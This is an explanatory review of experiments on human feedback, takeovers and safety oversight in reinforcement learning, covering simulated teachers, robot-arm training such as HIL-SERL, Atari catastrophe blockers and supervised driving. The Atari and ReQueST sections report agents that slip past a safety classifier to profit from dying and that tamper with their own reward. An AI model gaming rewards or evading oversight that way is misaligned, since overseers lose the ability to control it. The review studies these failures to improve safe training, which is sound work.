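In the first round, people taught the agents better than the program did. Both labelled the same pairs of clips, which showed an agent that had not yet learned anything about the tasks. After brief training on those labels, the agents taught by people scored 0.66, 0.87 and 1.01 on standing, walking and running, while those taught by the program scored 0.54, 0.69 and 0.96. The people and the program had agreed on only 58% to 75% of the pairs. Metcalf and colleagues attribute the people's advantage to ties, which people often declared and the program never did. This is consistent with B-Pref, where ties helped agents learn four-legged walking.

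The crowd's answers also became more consistent during training. Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for complete agreement, rose from about 0.1 in the first round to 0.45 in the last, just before the crowd's agents fell behind. Consistent answers weren't more useful early on either. In a separate test on first-round labels, agents that learned from the 100 pairs with the most agreement did worse on two of the three tasks than agents that learned from 100 random pairs, scoring 0.56 against 0.87 on walking.

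This experiment probably overstates how well people teach, because a majority of 50 voters makes fewer random errors than one tired teacher. It may also understate it, because the score is the engineer's formula, and an agent that did what the crowd wanted would lose points wherever the crowd and the formula disagreed. One agent that people had taught to walk was actually running, with both feet off the ground at once.

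Every agent in the comparison had either a teacher or the true reward, but not both. The experiment therefore shows how closely a program can imitate people as a source of feedback, but does not test whether adding human feedback would make training more efficient for an agent that already has a reward.

### A smaller study with individual teachers

The study by Muslimani and Taylor is closer to how one person would teach an agent. Before asking the person any questions, their program collects 50,000 steps of random behaviour and labels them all with the lowest possible reward, on the assumption that random behaviour is nearly always bad. The reward model learns from these labels first, so the person doesn't have to use answers to teach it that random behaviour is undesirable.

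The experiments with simulated teachers added the head start to four algorithms on nine tasks. It significantly improved learning speed or final performance in 23 of the 36 combinations and never made either significantly worse.

Sixteen people then compared clips in two simple simulated tasks, swinging up a pendulum and a pole on a moving cart. Each person taught one agent with the head start and one with ordinary PEBBLE, giving 40 answers per agent on the first task or 48 on the second. A session on one task took 60 to 90 minutes. The head start significantly improved either learning speed or final performance on both tasks, and on the cart task, its results were similar with human and simulated teachers.

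This is good evidence that an improvement found with a program can carry over to people. It's limited to two easy tasks, which the researchers picked because a few dozen answers are enough to solve them, and 12 of the 16 teachers had a background in AI or machine learning. Muslimani and Taylor found no significant differences by age, gender or education, but with groups this small, they could have missed quite large differences. The study compares two ways of using human answers and didn't include an agent that learned without human help.

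Although forty answers is far fewer than the 20,000 in some B-Pref experiments, giving them took a good part of a morning, perhaps because teachers had to wait while the agent trained. Counting only the answers would miss most of that time.

### What people's corrections are like

Takeovers need a more complicated simulated teacher than comparisons do, because the program has to decide when to step in as well as what to do next. One common design steps in whenever the robot's next action is much worse than an expert's would be, and then acts as the expert would. *Q-OIL* checked this design against people.

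Eight people who already knew how to teleoperate a robot supervised a simulated arm on three tasks, for 24 training runs and about 200,000 steps. They watched two camera views and could take over at any time with a hand-held controller. The researchers had separately trained an expert policy for each task, which let them estimate how many steps remained until success for any state and action.

People tended to take over after a stretch in which the robot arm had stopped getting closer to success or had slipped back. The common design would have predicted takeovers when the robot's next action was poor, but the quality of that action was nearly the same when people took over as at other moments. Responding to a lack of progress seems a natural way to supervise, since a person watching can't see that one movement is slightly wrong but can see that the arm has made no progress for a while.

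The corrections were often poor. The human action was better than the robot's own in only 51.8–69.9% of corrections. After a corrective action, the estimated time to finish averaged 3.16 times what it would have been after the best action, compared with 1.91 times for the actions in people's demonstrations. When a person took over, the arm ended up further from success than it started in 30.1% of cases.

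Some of this may come from the way *Q-OIL* measures quality. Its estimates come from the expert policy and may be too low for good strategies that the policy doesn't use, such as grasping an object from the other side. People's strategies did differ from the ones the robot ended up using. The controller also allowed only simple movements of the gripper, and correcting an arm in mid-motion is harder than demonstrating a task from the start.

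Even so, the numbers are a problem for algorithms that copy every correction as if an expert had made it. *Q-OIL* instead gives the agent a small bonus for the actions people took, which encourages it to explore around those actions without committing it to imitation. As people step in less often, the bonus has less influence, and the agent goes back to pursuing the task's own reward.

To test this, four people supervised six versions of intervention learning on two of the simulated tasks, for a total of 48 runs. The new method reached the highest success rates with the fewest interventions. Two established methods, including HIL-SERL's learning algorithm, failed to learn within the 8,000 or 12,000 steps allowed. All six learners had human help, so the experiment doesn't show directly how much experience the supervisor saved. Because these tasks have their own reward for success, it could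 have included a learner with the same reward and no supervisor for comparison.

### When the choice of simulated teacher changes the result

*Q-OIL* also shows that simulated supervisors who imitate people poorly can mislead researchers about which algorithm is best. The researchers ranked the six methods again with three simulated supervisors. The first stepped in at random, as often as people did. The second stepped in when the robot's next action was bad, and the third when recent progress had stalled. HIL-SERL's algorithm looked better with the random supervisor and worse with the second, which favoured HG-DAgger, a method that copies the corrections. Only the third produced the same ranking of all six methods as the four real people.

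The quality of the simulated corrections also mattered. When the program corrected the robot perfectly, most methods learned quickly and copying worked about as well as the other methods. With worse corrections, copying fell behind. A researcher who used only a perfect supervisor could reasonably but wrongly conclude that the methods would perform about equally well with people.

The progress-based supervisor is an improvement but still a crude model of a person. In new data, people took over at 17.5% of the moments when it predicted they would, compared with 11.4% for the supervisor that judges single actions and 8.4% for the random one. The team also tuned it on takeovers by people doing similar tasks, so its perfect ranking of six methods may not hold for other robots or less experienced supervisors.

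Simulated teachers are therefore best for testing whether an algorithm makes good use of feedback with certain properties. Researchers can use them to show that one algorithm needs a tenth as many answers as another, or that reversed answers do more damage than ties. Either result would be hard to establish with people, who would have to answer the same questions for hundreds of runs. A failure with a simulated teacher is informative too, but the crowd's better start on standing, walking and running is a reason not to treat results from simulated teachers as an upper limit on what people can achieve.

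Whether the feedback will have those properties, and how many hours it will take to give, depends on the people giving it. The experiments here support a modest claim about data efficiency, that better algorithms reduce the number of human answers or takeovers needed and that at least some of this reduction remains with real teachers. They don't establish that involving a person reduces the total effort of training, because the studies with people compared human-taught agents with each other, with agents taught by a program, or with agents that had the true reward from the start.

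## Experiments on physical robots

Several teams have trained the same robot learner both with and without live human corrections, a comparison that the studies of human teachers and simulated agents did not make. Some robots learned a task in minutes with corrections but could not do it at all after practising alone for the same time. The evidence that corrections save human time is weaker, because in most of these experiments someone had to watch the robot throughout its training.

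### How HIL-SERL trains a robot arm

HIL-SERL is the best-known of these systems. Luo, Xu and colleagues used it to teach robot arms to install computer parts, assemble an IKEA shelf and thread a timing belt over pulleys. They reported the results in *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (2024), and *Science Robotics* published the work in 2025.

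To prepare the reward for a task, an operator steers the arm and collects about 200 examples of success and 1,000 of failure, which takes around five minutes. A neural network learns to tell the two apart from camera images, generally with over 95% accuracy. While the arm trains, the network gives it a positive reward when the task is complete and 0 otherwise, so nobody has to write a formula for partial progress. Once the reward is ready, the operator records 20 to 30 demonstrations of about ten seconds each, which takes three to five minutes, not counting the time to reset the task between them.

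The arm now practises while the operator watches, ready to take over with a controller called a SpaceMouse if the arm gets stuck or heads for a state it can't recover from.

The program stores this experience in two buffers. The demonstration buffer starts with the recordings, the other buffer holds the arm's own steps, and corrections go into both. Each policy update draws half its examples from each buffer. Because the demonstration buffer is usually much smaller, training uses each human step far more often than each of the arm's own. For example, with 3,000 steps in the demonstration buffer and 30,000 in the other, a corrective step would come up 11 times as often as one of the arm's own steps.

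The learner uses the human steps, along with its own attempts, to estimate which actions lead to the reward. A reward counts for less the later it arrives, so the arm can abandon the operator's method if it finds a faster one.

At first, the operator steps in often and for long stretches to show ways of finishing the task from various positions. As the arm improves, short corrections are enough, and the share of steps under human control eventually reaches zero. Luo and colleagues advise operators not to repeatedly guide the arm all the way to success early in training, because the learner then overestimates its performance and training can become unstable.

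The trained arms succeeded in all 100 test attempts on each of 12 tasks. A perfect score in 100 attempts is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 3%. The table shows how long each task took to train and how HIL-SERL compares with policies that copied human data.

| Task | Training, hours | Success of the copying policy | Seconds per attempt, copying policy | Seconds per attempt, HIL-SERL |
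|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory card insertion | 1.5 | 29% | 8.3 | 4.8 |
| Solid-state drive assembly | 1 | 79% | 6.7 | 3.3 |
| USB grasping and insertion | 2.5 | 26% | 13.4 | 6.7 |
| Cable clipping | 1.25 | 95% | 7.2 | 4.2 |
| IKEA side panel 1 | 2 | 77% | 6.5 | 2.7 |
| IKEA side panel 2 | 1.75 | 79% | 5.0 | 2.4 |
| IKEA top panel | 1 | 35% | 8.9 | 2.4 |
| Car dashboard assembly | 2 | 41% | 20.3 | 8.8 |
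| Handing over an object | 2.5 | 79% | 16.1 | 13.6 |
| Timing belt assembly | 6 | 2% | 9.1 | 7.2 |
| Whipping out a Jenga block | 1.25 | 8% | – | – |
| Flipping an object in a pan | 1 | 46% | 3.9 | 3.8 |

The copying policies succeeded 49.7% of the time on average. HIL-SERL's training took just under 24 hours of robot time in total for the 12 tasks. For most of the tasks, the operator must have spent about as long, since the operator supervises the training. Preparation took additional time.

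### What the corrections contributed

The gap between 100% and 49.7% shows that reinforcement learning made better use of human data than copying did. It doesn't measure the value of human corrections, because the copying policy also received them on ten of the 12 tasks. On those tasks, Luo and colleagues trained the copying policy with HG-DAgger. They cloned the same number of demonstrations as HIL-SERL used, ran the resulting policy for the same number of attempts and aimed for a similar number of corrections per attempt.

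For the Jenga and flipping tasks, where takeovers are awkward, the copying policy learned from 50 and 200 demonstrations respectively instead. In the Jenga task, the arm uses a whip to knock one block out of a tower, and human corrections during training would have been impractical. HIL-SERL learned this task from 30 demonstrations and its own practice, so it achieved at least one of the 12 perfect scores without live correction.

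To find out what the corrections added, Luo and colleagues retrained the arm on three of the tasks without them.

| Training | Memory card | Dashboard | Flipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full HIL-SERL | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Reinforcement learning with 200 demonstrations, no corrections | 48% | 0% | 100% |
| Reinforcement learning with neither | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Cloning of 200 demonstrations | 12% | 35% | 46% |

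Without any human data, the arm learned nothing, presumably because it never came across the reward. With 200 demonstrations, it mastered flipping, inserted the memory card about half the time and failed completely on the dashboard. Corrections therefore made a large difference on two of the three tasks, even though the learner without them had several times as many demonstrations.

This comparison isn't equal in human time, though. At ten seconds each, 200 demonstrations take about 33 minutes to record, while the full method trained for 1.5 hours on the memory card task and two hours on the dashboard task. Luo and colleagues also never trained an arm with corrections but no demonstrations, so they can't tell whether an operator who will supervise anyway needs to record demonstrations first.

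Liu et al. provide a better-matched comparison. To test AutoSERL, their automatic substitute for the operator, they also trained HIL-SERL and its predecessor SERL, which has no live corrections, and gave both 20 demonstrations. On plug insertion, HIL-SERL succeeded in all 50 test attempts after eight minutes of training, and SERL succeeded in none. The results were the same on drawer opening after 45 minutes of training each. On USB insertion, HIL-SERL succeeded in all 50 attempts after six minutes, while SERL succeeded in 20 of 50 after eight.

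This is the most direct evidence that human corrections save robot time. It doesn't show how much, because Liu et al. stopped SERL long before it matched the method with corrections, and it might never have done so. It also doesn't show that corrections save human time, since SERL needs no one to correct it, but an operator who spends eight minutes watching gets a working policy.

*UniIntervene++* reports a similar result for two harder tasks, moving a ring and folding a towel. SERL, which had no help during training, ended at 0% on both, while HIL-SERL reached 83% on the ring task and 75% on the towel task.

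### Treating a takeover as a penalty

HIL-SERL needs a reward in addition to the operator's help. *RLIF* (Luo, Dong and colleagues, 2023) removes this requirement by using the operator's takeovers as the reward signal. The robot's last action before a takeover gets −1, and every other step gets 0. Reinforcement learning then searches for behaviour that leads to as few takeovers as possible. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, an action that leads to a takeover ten steps later has a return of about −0.90, so the penalty also discourages the earlier movements that led to the takeover.

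Luo and colleagues give the example of a safety driver who slams on the brakes just before a collision. A car that copies the driver learns to brake hard at the last moment. If the car is instead penalised for the takeover, it learns to avoid situations where the driver has to brake.

The supervisor therefore has to notice when the robot is doing the task badly, but doesn't have to be good at the task. In mostly simulated tests with programs as supervisors, RLIF did two to three times as well on average as the best versions of DAgger, and its lead was larger when the supervisor was less skilled. Luo and colleagues also trained a physical arm with a human supervisor. A robot trained this way learns only what its supervisor objects to, so if the supervisor looks away while the arm scrapes the socket, the scraping gets the same reward of 0 as a good movement.

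Peng, Liu and Zhou (2025) tested a related idea on a four-legged robot and a wheeled delivery robot in *Data-Efficient Learning from Human Interventions for Mobile Robots*. When the person takes over, the program assigns a value of +1 to the person's action and −1 to the action the robot was about to take. It carries these values back to earlier steps and also trains the policy to copy the person. The method uses no reward function and no prior training.

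In one task, the delivery robot had to drive down a 20-metre corridor without hitting obstacles or people, using only camera and depth images. In the other, both robots had to follow a walking person at a distance of about four metres. Training took 2,000 steps at five steps per second, or just under seven minutes of supervision. With pauses for hardware and computation, it took up to 15 minutes, and the human supervisor was probably present throughout.

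Peng and colleagues compared the results with a policy cloned from about 2,000 steps of human driving:

| Corridor test, 20 attempts each | Cloned policy | Trained with takeovers |
|---|---|---|
| Driving straight | 25% | 100% |
| Avoiding fixed obstacles | 50% | 85% |
| Avoiding a walking person | 45% | 90% |
| Emergency stop | 60% | 100% |

The cloned policy often got stuck in unfamiliar positions, such as facing a wall. When the task was to follow a person, the four-legged robot trained with takeovers succeeded in every test, while the one with a cloned policy lost the person at every sharp turn.

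This study comes closest to holding human time constant. When a person spent about seven minutes watching and correcting the robot, the resulting policies were much better than when a person spent about the same time driving it. This fits the theory of covariate shift, since only the corrections covered positions the robot had got itself into.

Peng and colleagues compared training with and without a supervisor in a driving simulator, but not on a physical robot. In the simulator, ordinary reinforcement learning learned hardly anything useful in 40,000 steps, while the methods with a supervisor made clear progress. However, the supervisor was a program that had itself trained for 20 million steps, so the 40,000 steps leave out most of the experience behind that progress.

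### Replacing the operator with rules

The next question is whether a person has to make these corrections. Liu et al. identified three main situations in which operators step in during HIL-SERL training: the arm hovers around one spot, it keeps moving away from the target because it evaluates its actions incorrectly, or it is in danger of hitting an obstacle or getting caught on one.

AutoSERL handles these situations with rules based on the path of a single demonstration:

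- **Straying.** A window slides along the recorded path as the attempt proceeds. If the gripper is more than 2 cm from the nearest point in the window, the program steers it there, unless that would mean going backwards.
- **Getting stuck.** If the arm advances less than 5 mm in 20 steps while it is close to the object, the program moves it back to a safe point and replays part of the demonstration.
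- **Stopping.** Once the arm completes an attempt with fewer than ten interventions, the program switches the rules off for good.

Liu et al. measured how many minutes of training each method needed before the arm succeeded in 50 out of 50 attempts.

| Task | AutoSERL | HIL-SERL |
|---|---|---|
| USB insertion | 8 | 6 |
| Plug insertion | 8 | 8 |
| Hanging up a clothes hanger | 33 | 48 |
| Hanging up a correction tape | 25 | 60 |
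| Hanging up a spoon | 35 | 70 |
| Opening a drawer | 45 | 45 |

AutoSERL needed no more time than HIL-SERL on five of the six tasks, and took 154 minutes in total against HIL-SERL's 237. It used one demonstration per task, while HIL-SERL used 20. On plug insertion, the trained policy took 54 steps and the demonstration 99, so the arm was not just retracing the recorded path.

However, the conditions favoured the rules, because every attempt began from the same position, which suits a method built around one recorded path. Liu et al. also tested plug insertion with starting positions that varied by up to 3 cm in each direction. AutoSERL again did better than SERL, but this test did not include HIL-SERL. People also marked the successes by hand, so the training still took some of their time. A classifier like the one in HIL-SERL could probably do this after a few minutes of data collection.

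Further tests showed that automatic help can harm learning. When Liu et al. removed the rule for when the arm got stuck but kept the sliding window, the arm learned less well than with no help, apparently because the window guided it into places where it jammed. When they left the rules on throughout, performance on the drawer rose for about 19,500 steps and then declined. Reducing help over time, as HIL-SERL does, may therefore aid learning as well as give the operator a rest.

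### Learning when to step in

Fixed rules can't cover every way a robot can fail, so *UniIntervene* (2026) uses a trained model to estimate how much progress the arm is making towards its goal. When the estimate stalls or falls for several steps, the program finds a similar situation in a memory of past intervention episodes, picks a promising state that followed it and steers the arm towards that state.

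Over five tasks, the share of training steps under human control fell from 34.3% with HIL-SERL to 14.6% with UniIntervene, a 57% reduction. Success rose from 81 to 88 out of 100 test attempts, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The 14.6% doesn't include the work of building the memory before training starts. *UniIntervene* acknowledges that people remain important for rare, unsafe or unfamiliar failures.

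Its successor, *UniIntervene++*, from October 2026, lets the program choose among three controllers. The arm can follow its own policy, return to a demonstrated path, or run a task-specific planner that uses the estimated positions of objects. The program improves its choices through trial and error. The arm must also work unaided at regular intervals so that the program can assess how good the policy has become.

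The researchers tested this system against three earlier ones on five tasks, with 60 attempts per task after training.

| Method | Average success | Training steps under human control | Success on ring transfer | Success on USB insertion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HIL-SERL | 83.7% | 54.0% | 83.3% | 90.0% |
| AutoSERL | 73.7% | 14.3% | 53.3% | 88.3% |
| UniIntervene | 83.7% | 18.8% | 85.0% | 90.0% |
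| UniIntervene++ | 89.7% | 0.8% | 88.3% | 96.7% |

AutoSERL did noticeably worse here than in its own paper. It nearly matched HIL-SERL on USB insertion, a task like those it was designed for, with people controlling only 3.9% of the steps. On ring transfer it fell 30 points behind. In one attempt the gripper closed without catching the ring, and the rules then led the arm back to the recorded path without reopening the gripper, so the arm reached the target without the ring. On some tasks the rules alone never produced more successes during training, and people had to step in.

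UniIntervene++ almost eliminated human control of the arm, but automatic or human assistance still controlled it for 56% of the training steps. Without the task-specific program, the policy ended at 0% on both ring transfer and towel folding, the same as with no assistance. This suggests that a robot learning such tasks needs a lot of help, though not necessarily from a person present during training. Somebody has to build a suitable planning program for each task, and *UniIntervene++* doesn't count that work.

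The two papers come from the same university group and use the same type of arm, but their HIL-SERL figures differ widely. On whiteboard wiping with HIL-SERL, the operator controlled 30.5% of the steps in the first paper and 63.1% in the second. With UniIntervene, the operator controlled 10.9% in both. A percentage reduction in human intervention therefore depends a good deal on how readily the operator stepped in during the comparison run.

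### Getting more from each correction

E2HiL, from January 2026, keeps the human operator but changes which examples the learner uses. Some examples make the policy settle on one way of acting too early, and others hardly affect it. Deng and colleagues estimate how strongly each example would change the policy's entropy, a measure of how varied its actions are, and leave out the 5% of each batch with the weakest estimated effect and the 10% with the strongest.

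Most of the discarded examples came from human interventions. In one task, interventions affected entropy on average about 50 times as much as the robot's own steps did (10.3 against 0.2 on the study's measure). Corrections can evidently teach a robot a lot quickly, but some also stop it from exploring. In a task where a cube could be in either of two positions, the learner trained on the filtered examples mastered the first position and kept exploring until it found the second.

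Deng and colleagues report 9.3% fewer human interventions and 24.9% higher success over ten tasks. The first figure appears to be in percentage points. On the six tasks with full results, the share of steps under human control fell from 59.4% to 50.0%. This is a relative reduction of 16%, which is the figure to compare with UniIntervene's 57%. Success on these tasks rose from 66.7% to 84.2%, so the main benefit was a better policy from a similar amount of human help.

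These percentages don't include the time an operator spends watching. In an hour of training with 54% of steps under human control, the operator steers for about 32 minutes and watches for 28. With 0.8%, the operator steers for less than half a minute but may still have to watch for the rest of the hour, because UniIntervene++ keeps human takeover as a safety measure. Less intervention saves the operator time only if they can safely do something else or supervise several robots at once.

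### Robots that learn while they work

Supervision is more worthwhile if the robot does useful work during it. Sirius, which Liu, Nasiriany and colleagues (2022) presented in *Robot Learning on the Job*, is an early example. A person monitors a working robot and takes over when it is about to fail, which keeps the work reliable. The system stores these episodes and regularly retrains the policy by a form of behaviour cloning that gives some steps more weight than others. Its developers left reducing the burden of constant monitoring to future work and hoped that robots would learn to detect their own errors.

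The robotics company Physical Intelligence applied the idea on a much larger scale. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π∗0.6*, started with a vision-language-action model, a large network that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. Their training method, RECAP, has three steps, which they can repeat:

1. The robot does the task, people can correct it, and each attempt gets a label for success or failure.
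2. A second network learns from all the data to predict how many steps remain until success.
3. The program uses these predictions to mark each action as better or worse than expected, and trains the policy on all the actions together with their marks.

When the robot is in use, the policy receives the "better" mark, so it produces the kind of action that sped up the task in training. The policy can therefore learn from failed attempts as well as good ones, whereas plain cloning would copy both.

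On some of the hardest tasks, RECAP more than doubled the jobs completed per hour and roughly halved the failure rate. One robot made espresso for 13 hours straight. Another folded unfamiliar laundry in a new home for over two hours without interruption. The company's robots also assembled boxes for real packaging in a factory.

These results show that robots can keep improving after their initial training, but not how much of the improvement comes from corrections. RECAP combines corrections, which are optional, with the robot's own practice and labels for each attempt. The starting model had also learned from tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations. Even 10,000 hours is about five years of full-time work for one person, while HIL-SERL needs hours or minutes for a single narrow task. The large model can reuse its demonstrations across many tasks, so the human effort per task depends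 on how many it learns.

*ROVE* (2026), from XPENG Robotics, uses a humanoid robot with fingered hands that is difficult to correct. An operator controls it through motion capture and a virtual-reality headset. After taking over, even skilled operators hesitate or pull a hand back while they adjust to the robot's posture. HG-DAgger, which copies these movements along with the useful ones, produced policies that did worse than the policy trained on demonstrations alone. People's corrections were often poor in *Q-OIL* too, but in *ROVE* copying them was worse than having no corrections.

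ROVE treats the first part of each takeover as unreliable and gives more weight to the recoveries that worked best. Over three rounds of practice and correction, the success rate rose from 45% to 80% for wiping a whiteboard and from 56.7% to 86.7% for putting bread in a toaster.

The researchers also tried placing the penalty for a failure at the start of the takeover, much as RLIF does, instead of after the operator has adjusted. With other settings equal, success on the whiteboard task fell from 65% to 50%. This is weak evidence against RLIF's timing, because with 20 attempts per policy the difference is only three successes.

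The procedure also takes a lot of human time. A supervisor watches for signs of failure and pauses the robot, and the operator then matches the robot's posture before the supervisor switches control. The researchers cut this pause from the recordings, so the recordings are shorter than the time people spent working.

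## Experiments that count harm during training

Most of the robot experiments measured success, but a robot that collided often during training can still pass every test. Fewer studies count the harm done during training, and nearly all of them use games and simulators, where accidents do no real damage. In these studies, human supervision greatly reduced unsafe events during training and eliminated them in two games. There is much weaker evidence that the trained agents are safer when they act without supervision. In the main driving benchmark, agents trained under supervision later crashed about as often as the best agents trained without it.

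### Blocking disastrous actions in Atari games

In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) tried to train agents to play three Atari games without a single catastrophe. They defined a catastrophe as an action that the human overseer finds unacceptable even at the start of training, and chose one type of catastrophe for each game. An overseer can avert all three types at the last moment, so they need to recognise danger but don't need to be skilled at the game.

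Training had three stages:

1. For about four hours, a person watches every frame of the slowed-down game. If the agent proposes a catastrophic action, the person substitutes a safe one and the agent receives a penalty.
2. An image classifier called the Blocker learns to imitate the person's decisions. The researchers set it to err on the side of caution, so it blocks some harmless actions too.
3. The person leaves, the game returns to full speed, and the Blocker guards the agent for another 12 to 24 hours of training.

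Two members of the research team acted as overseers.

| Game | Catastrophe | Without oversight | With the person, then the Blocker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | Moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen | More than 10,000 | 0 |
| Space Invaders | Shooting one's own defensive barriers | More than 10,000 | 0 |
| Road Runner | Losing a life on the first level | More than 10,000 (0.005 per frame) | 0.0001 per frame |

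The Blocker cut the death rate in Road Runner 50-fold, but at that rate the agent would still die about 1,600 times in 16 million frames. With an earlier version of the Blocker, deaths were rare at first but rose almost to the level of the unguarded agent after 16 million frames.

The failure arose because a character that dies at the right moment gets to repeat part of the first level, where the agent scores more than on the second. The Blocker prevented the usual way of doing this, but the agent found another: running along the top of the screen to the right-hand corner and waiting for the Coyote. This position looks unlike the others in the game, and the Blocker apparently failed to detect the danger. Saunders and colleagues then spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the 20,000 human-labelled frames and retrained the Blocker, which reduced the death rate from 0.002 per frame to 0.0001.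 Some of the failure was therefore due to human labelling errors. But an agent that gains reward from a catastrophe will also tend to find whatever gaps the classifier has, and it can keep searching long after the person has stopped supervising it.

Agents that were heavily penalized for each catastrophe but not blocked from causing one had far fewer catastrophes than unguarded agents, but never stopped completely. In Pong, this was because an agent that had learned to stay away from the bottom of the screen received no more penalties, and further training could then make it forget what it had learned. Even in an agent that had mastered the game, the probability of choosing the catastrophic action kept drifting between one in a billion and 0.3.

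The same test indicates how the Pong agent would behave without its guard. While it was still learning, it attempted a catastrophe about once in 80 games. When the researchers switched off learning and made it always choose its most probable action, the attempts stopped. An agent that keeps learning after deployment, as some robots do, may therefore need its guard permanently.

### Why the labour does not scale

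Saunders and colleagues estimate the overseer's time, C, with a simple formula:

C = t × ρ × N

Here t is the time a person needs per frame, ρ is the number of frames watched for each attempted catastrophe, and N is the number of attempted catastrophes the Blocker needs as examples. For Pong, the person's total time is 0.8 seconds × 166 × 120, or about 4.4 hours.

The total was this low because an untrained agent attempts catastrophes constantly. The less often an agent attempts them, the longer a person must watch to collect examples for training the Blocker. After 200,000 frames, the Pong agent attempted a catastrophe only about once every 100,000 frames. If it had attempted them that rarely from the start, collecting 120 examples to teach the Blocker to protect one strip of the screen would have taken 110 days of watching around the clock, or about 333 eight-hour working days.

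Dangers that appear late in a task also require many hours of human oversight. In Montezuma's Revenge, where the character can die by walking off a ledge, an agent of that period might have needed 100 million frames to reach every room with a ledge. Saunders and colleagues estimate that overseeing it would take at least a year. They suggest that agents could seek out catastrophes early or learn to predict the results of their actions, or that the overseer could rest while the agent is far from danger.

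*Improving Safety in Reinforcement Learning Using Model-Based Architectures and Human Intervention* (Prakash, Khatwani and colleagues, 2019) tested the last suggestion in two small grid worlds. A person blocked dangerous moves for at most 1,000 steps before a Blocker took over. Meanwhile, the agent learned a world model, a network that predicts the next state and reward, and used it to plan its first moves. The table gives the number of catastrophes during training.

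| Environment | Neither | Blocker only | World model only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4×4 grid with fire | 162 | 54 | 49 | 7 |
| Island surrounded by water | 188 | 157 | 100 | 22 |

Combining the world model with a Blocker worked best, but the world model alone did slightly better than the Blocker alone on the first task and much better on the second, so much of the protection came from planning rather than human judgment. On the island, the combined method's Blocker had caught every dangerous move in a separate set of test examples, yet the agent still reached the water 22 times, probably because it later got into situations that the test examples didn't cover.

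### Asking people about imagined behaviour

Blocking works only if a person or classifier reacts in time. Ordinary preference feedback comes even later, because people judge behaviour after the agent has acted. Peng and colleagues give this as one reason for using live takeovers on their mobile robots. The ReQueST method instead asks people to judge behaviour before the agent acts.

Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback*, tested it in a simulated arena where an agent has to collect three apples without falling off the edge:

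1. Twenty contractors explored the arena for eight hours each, with instructions to avoid the edge. Their 15,000 recordings trained a world model that generates video of what would happen after a given series of movements.
2. A contractor watched 500 imagined clips and drew a curve for each, showing how good or bad every moment was. A reward model learned to predict these curves.
3. The program searched for imagined behaviour that the reward model scored very high or very low, where its mistakes are most likely to matter. A contractor judged 200 of these clips, and the reward model learned from the corrections.
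4. The agent then entered the arena. It imagined 128 possible courses of action, followed the best one for 50 steps and planned again.

ReQueST produced 3 to 20 times fewer falls during training than standard reinforcement learning. The standard agent, even in its best case, fell more than 900 times before it learned not to. All the falls in ReQueST's training were mistakes by contractors exploring the arena. Rahtz and colleagues expect that more careful contractors could bring the number close to zero. With a physical robot, however, a contractor's mistakes would damage the machine as much as the agent's own.

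The method took about 170 hours of human work and produced a less capable agent. It ate two apples on average, compared with three for the standard agent and one for an agent moving at random. The researchers also had to program a bonus for eating an apple, because the human curves alone would have rewarded standing next to one.

In a second arena, the agent could tamper with its own reward, which depended on the distance between two blocks that it was supposed to leave alone. The standard agent pushed the blocks apart, which kept its reward high even if it collected no apples. ReQueST was the only method that learned the task.

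The most encouraging result came when Rahtz and colleagues removed every recording in which a contractor had fallen or touched a block, then trained a new world model and collected new judgments. The new agents were not significantly less safe. An agent can evidently learn to avoid falling without data on falls, provided that people can show it what being close to the edge looks like.

Some dangers have no such warning zone. Rahtz and colleagues give the example of a robot holding a porcelain cup over a stone floor, where the cup is safe until the robot opens its gripper. The method also depends on people recognising danger, and they may not if an agent subtly interferes with its reward.

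### Driving with a person ready to take over

Driving studies offer the clearest comparison between harm during training and harm afterwards, because several use the same simulator, MetaDrive. It generates roads with traffic, cones and other obstacles. Researchers train the agent on one set of roads, then test it driving alone on another. They count one safety violation each time the car hits a vehicle or an obstacle.

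Li and colleagues tested their method, HACO, in a driving simulator with a real person at a steering wheel. The person took over when a crash seemed likely and drove the car out of danger. Their bound on failures depends on how reliably the supervisor steps in. The agent received no reward from the simulator. It learned to prefer the person's actions to the ones they replaced, and to need fewer takeovers. Training took about 50 minutes and 30,000 steps, and the person was in control for 8,316 of those steps.

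The main comparison is with two standard reinforcement learning algorithms, SAC and PPO, trained for a million steps without supervision. In one version, the agent received a fixed penalty for each crash. In the other, the program adjusted the penalty during training to keep crashes below a set limit.

| Driver | Training steps | Crashes in training | Crashes per test drive | Test drives completed |
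|---|---|---|---|---|
| HACO, with a human supervisor | 30,000 | 30 | 0.79 | 83% |
| SAC, adjusted penalty | 1,000,000 | 1,840 | 0.72 | 73% |
| SAC, fixed penalty | 1,000,000 | 2,760 | 0.73 | 82% |
| PPO, adjusted penalty | 1,000,000 | 11,640 | 1.18 | 51% |
| PPO, fixed penalty | 1,000,000 | 24,340 | 3.41 | 69% |
| Cloned from about an hour of human driving | 36,000 | – | 1.00 | 1% |
| Human expert | – | – | 0.16 | 98% |

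HACO had about one-sixtieth as many crashes during training as the safest unsupervised learner. When it drove alone, it crashed about as often as the two SAC agents, and the small differences among the three were well within the variation between runs. All three crashed four to five times as often as the human expert.

*HAIM-DRL* (Huang, Sheng and colleagues, 2024) obtained almost the same result with a method that also teaches the car not to disturb the traffic behind it. One driver with seven years' experience supervised 30,000 steps over about 65 minutes and controlled the car for 7,759 of them. The agent crashed 30 times in training, compared with 1,980 times for SAC with the adjusted penalty. Driving on its own, it averaged 0.76 crashes per drive, compared with 0.78 for SAC and 0.03 for the human driver. Huang and colleagues suggest that future work relax the method's reliance on near-perfect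 human experts.

These results come from very few human supervisors. Li and colleagues ran HACO three times, with one person supervising each run. The same group's earlier study used a driving program as the guardian, so it doesn't show how well a person can do that job.

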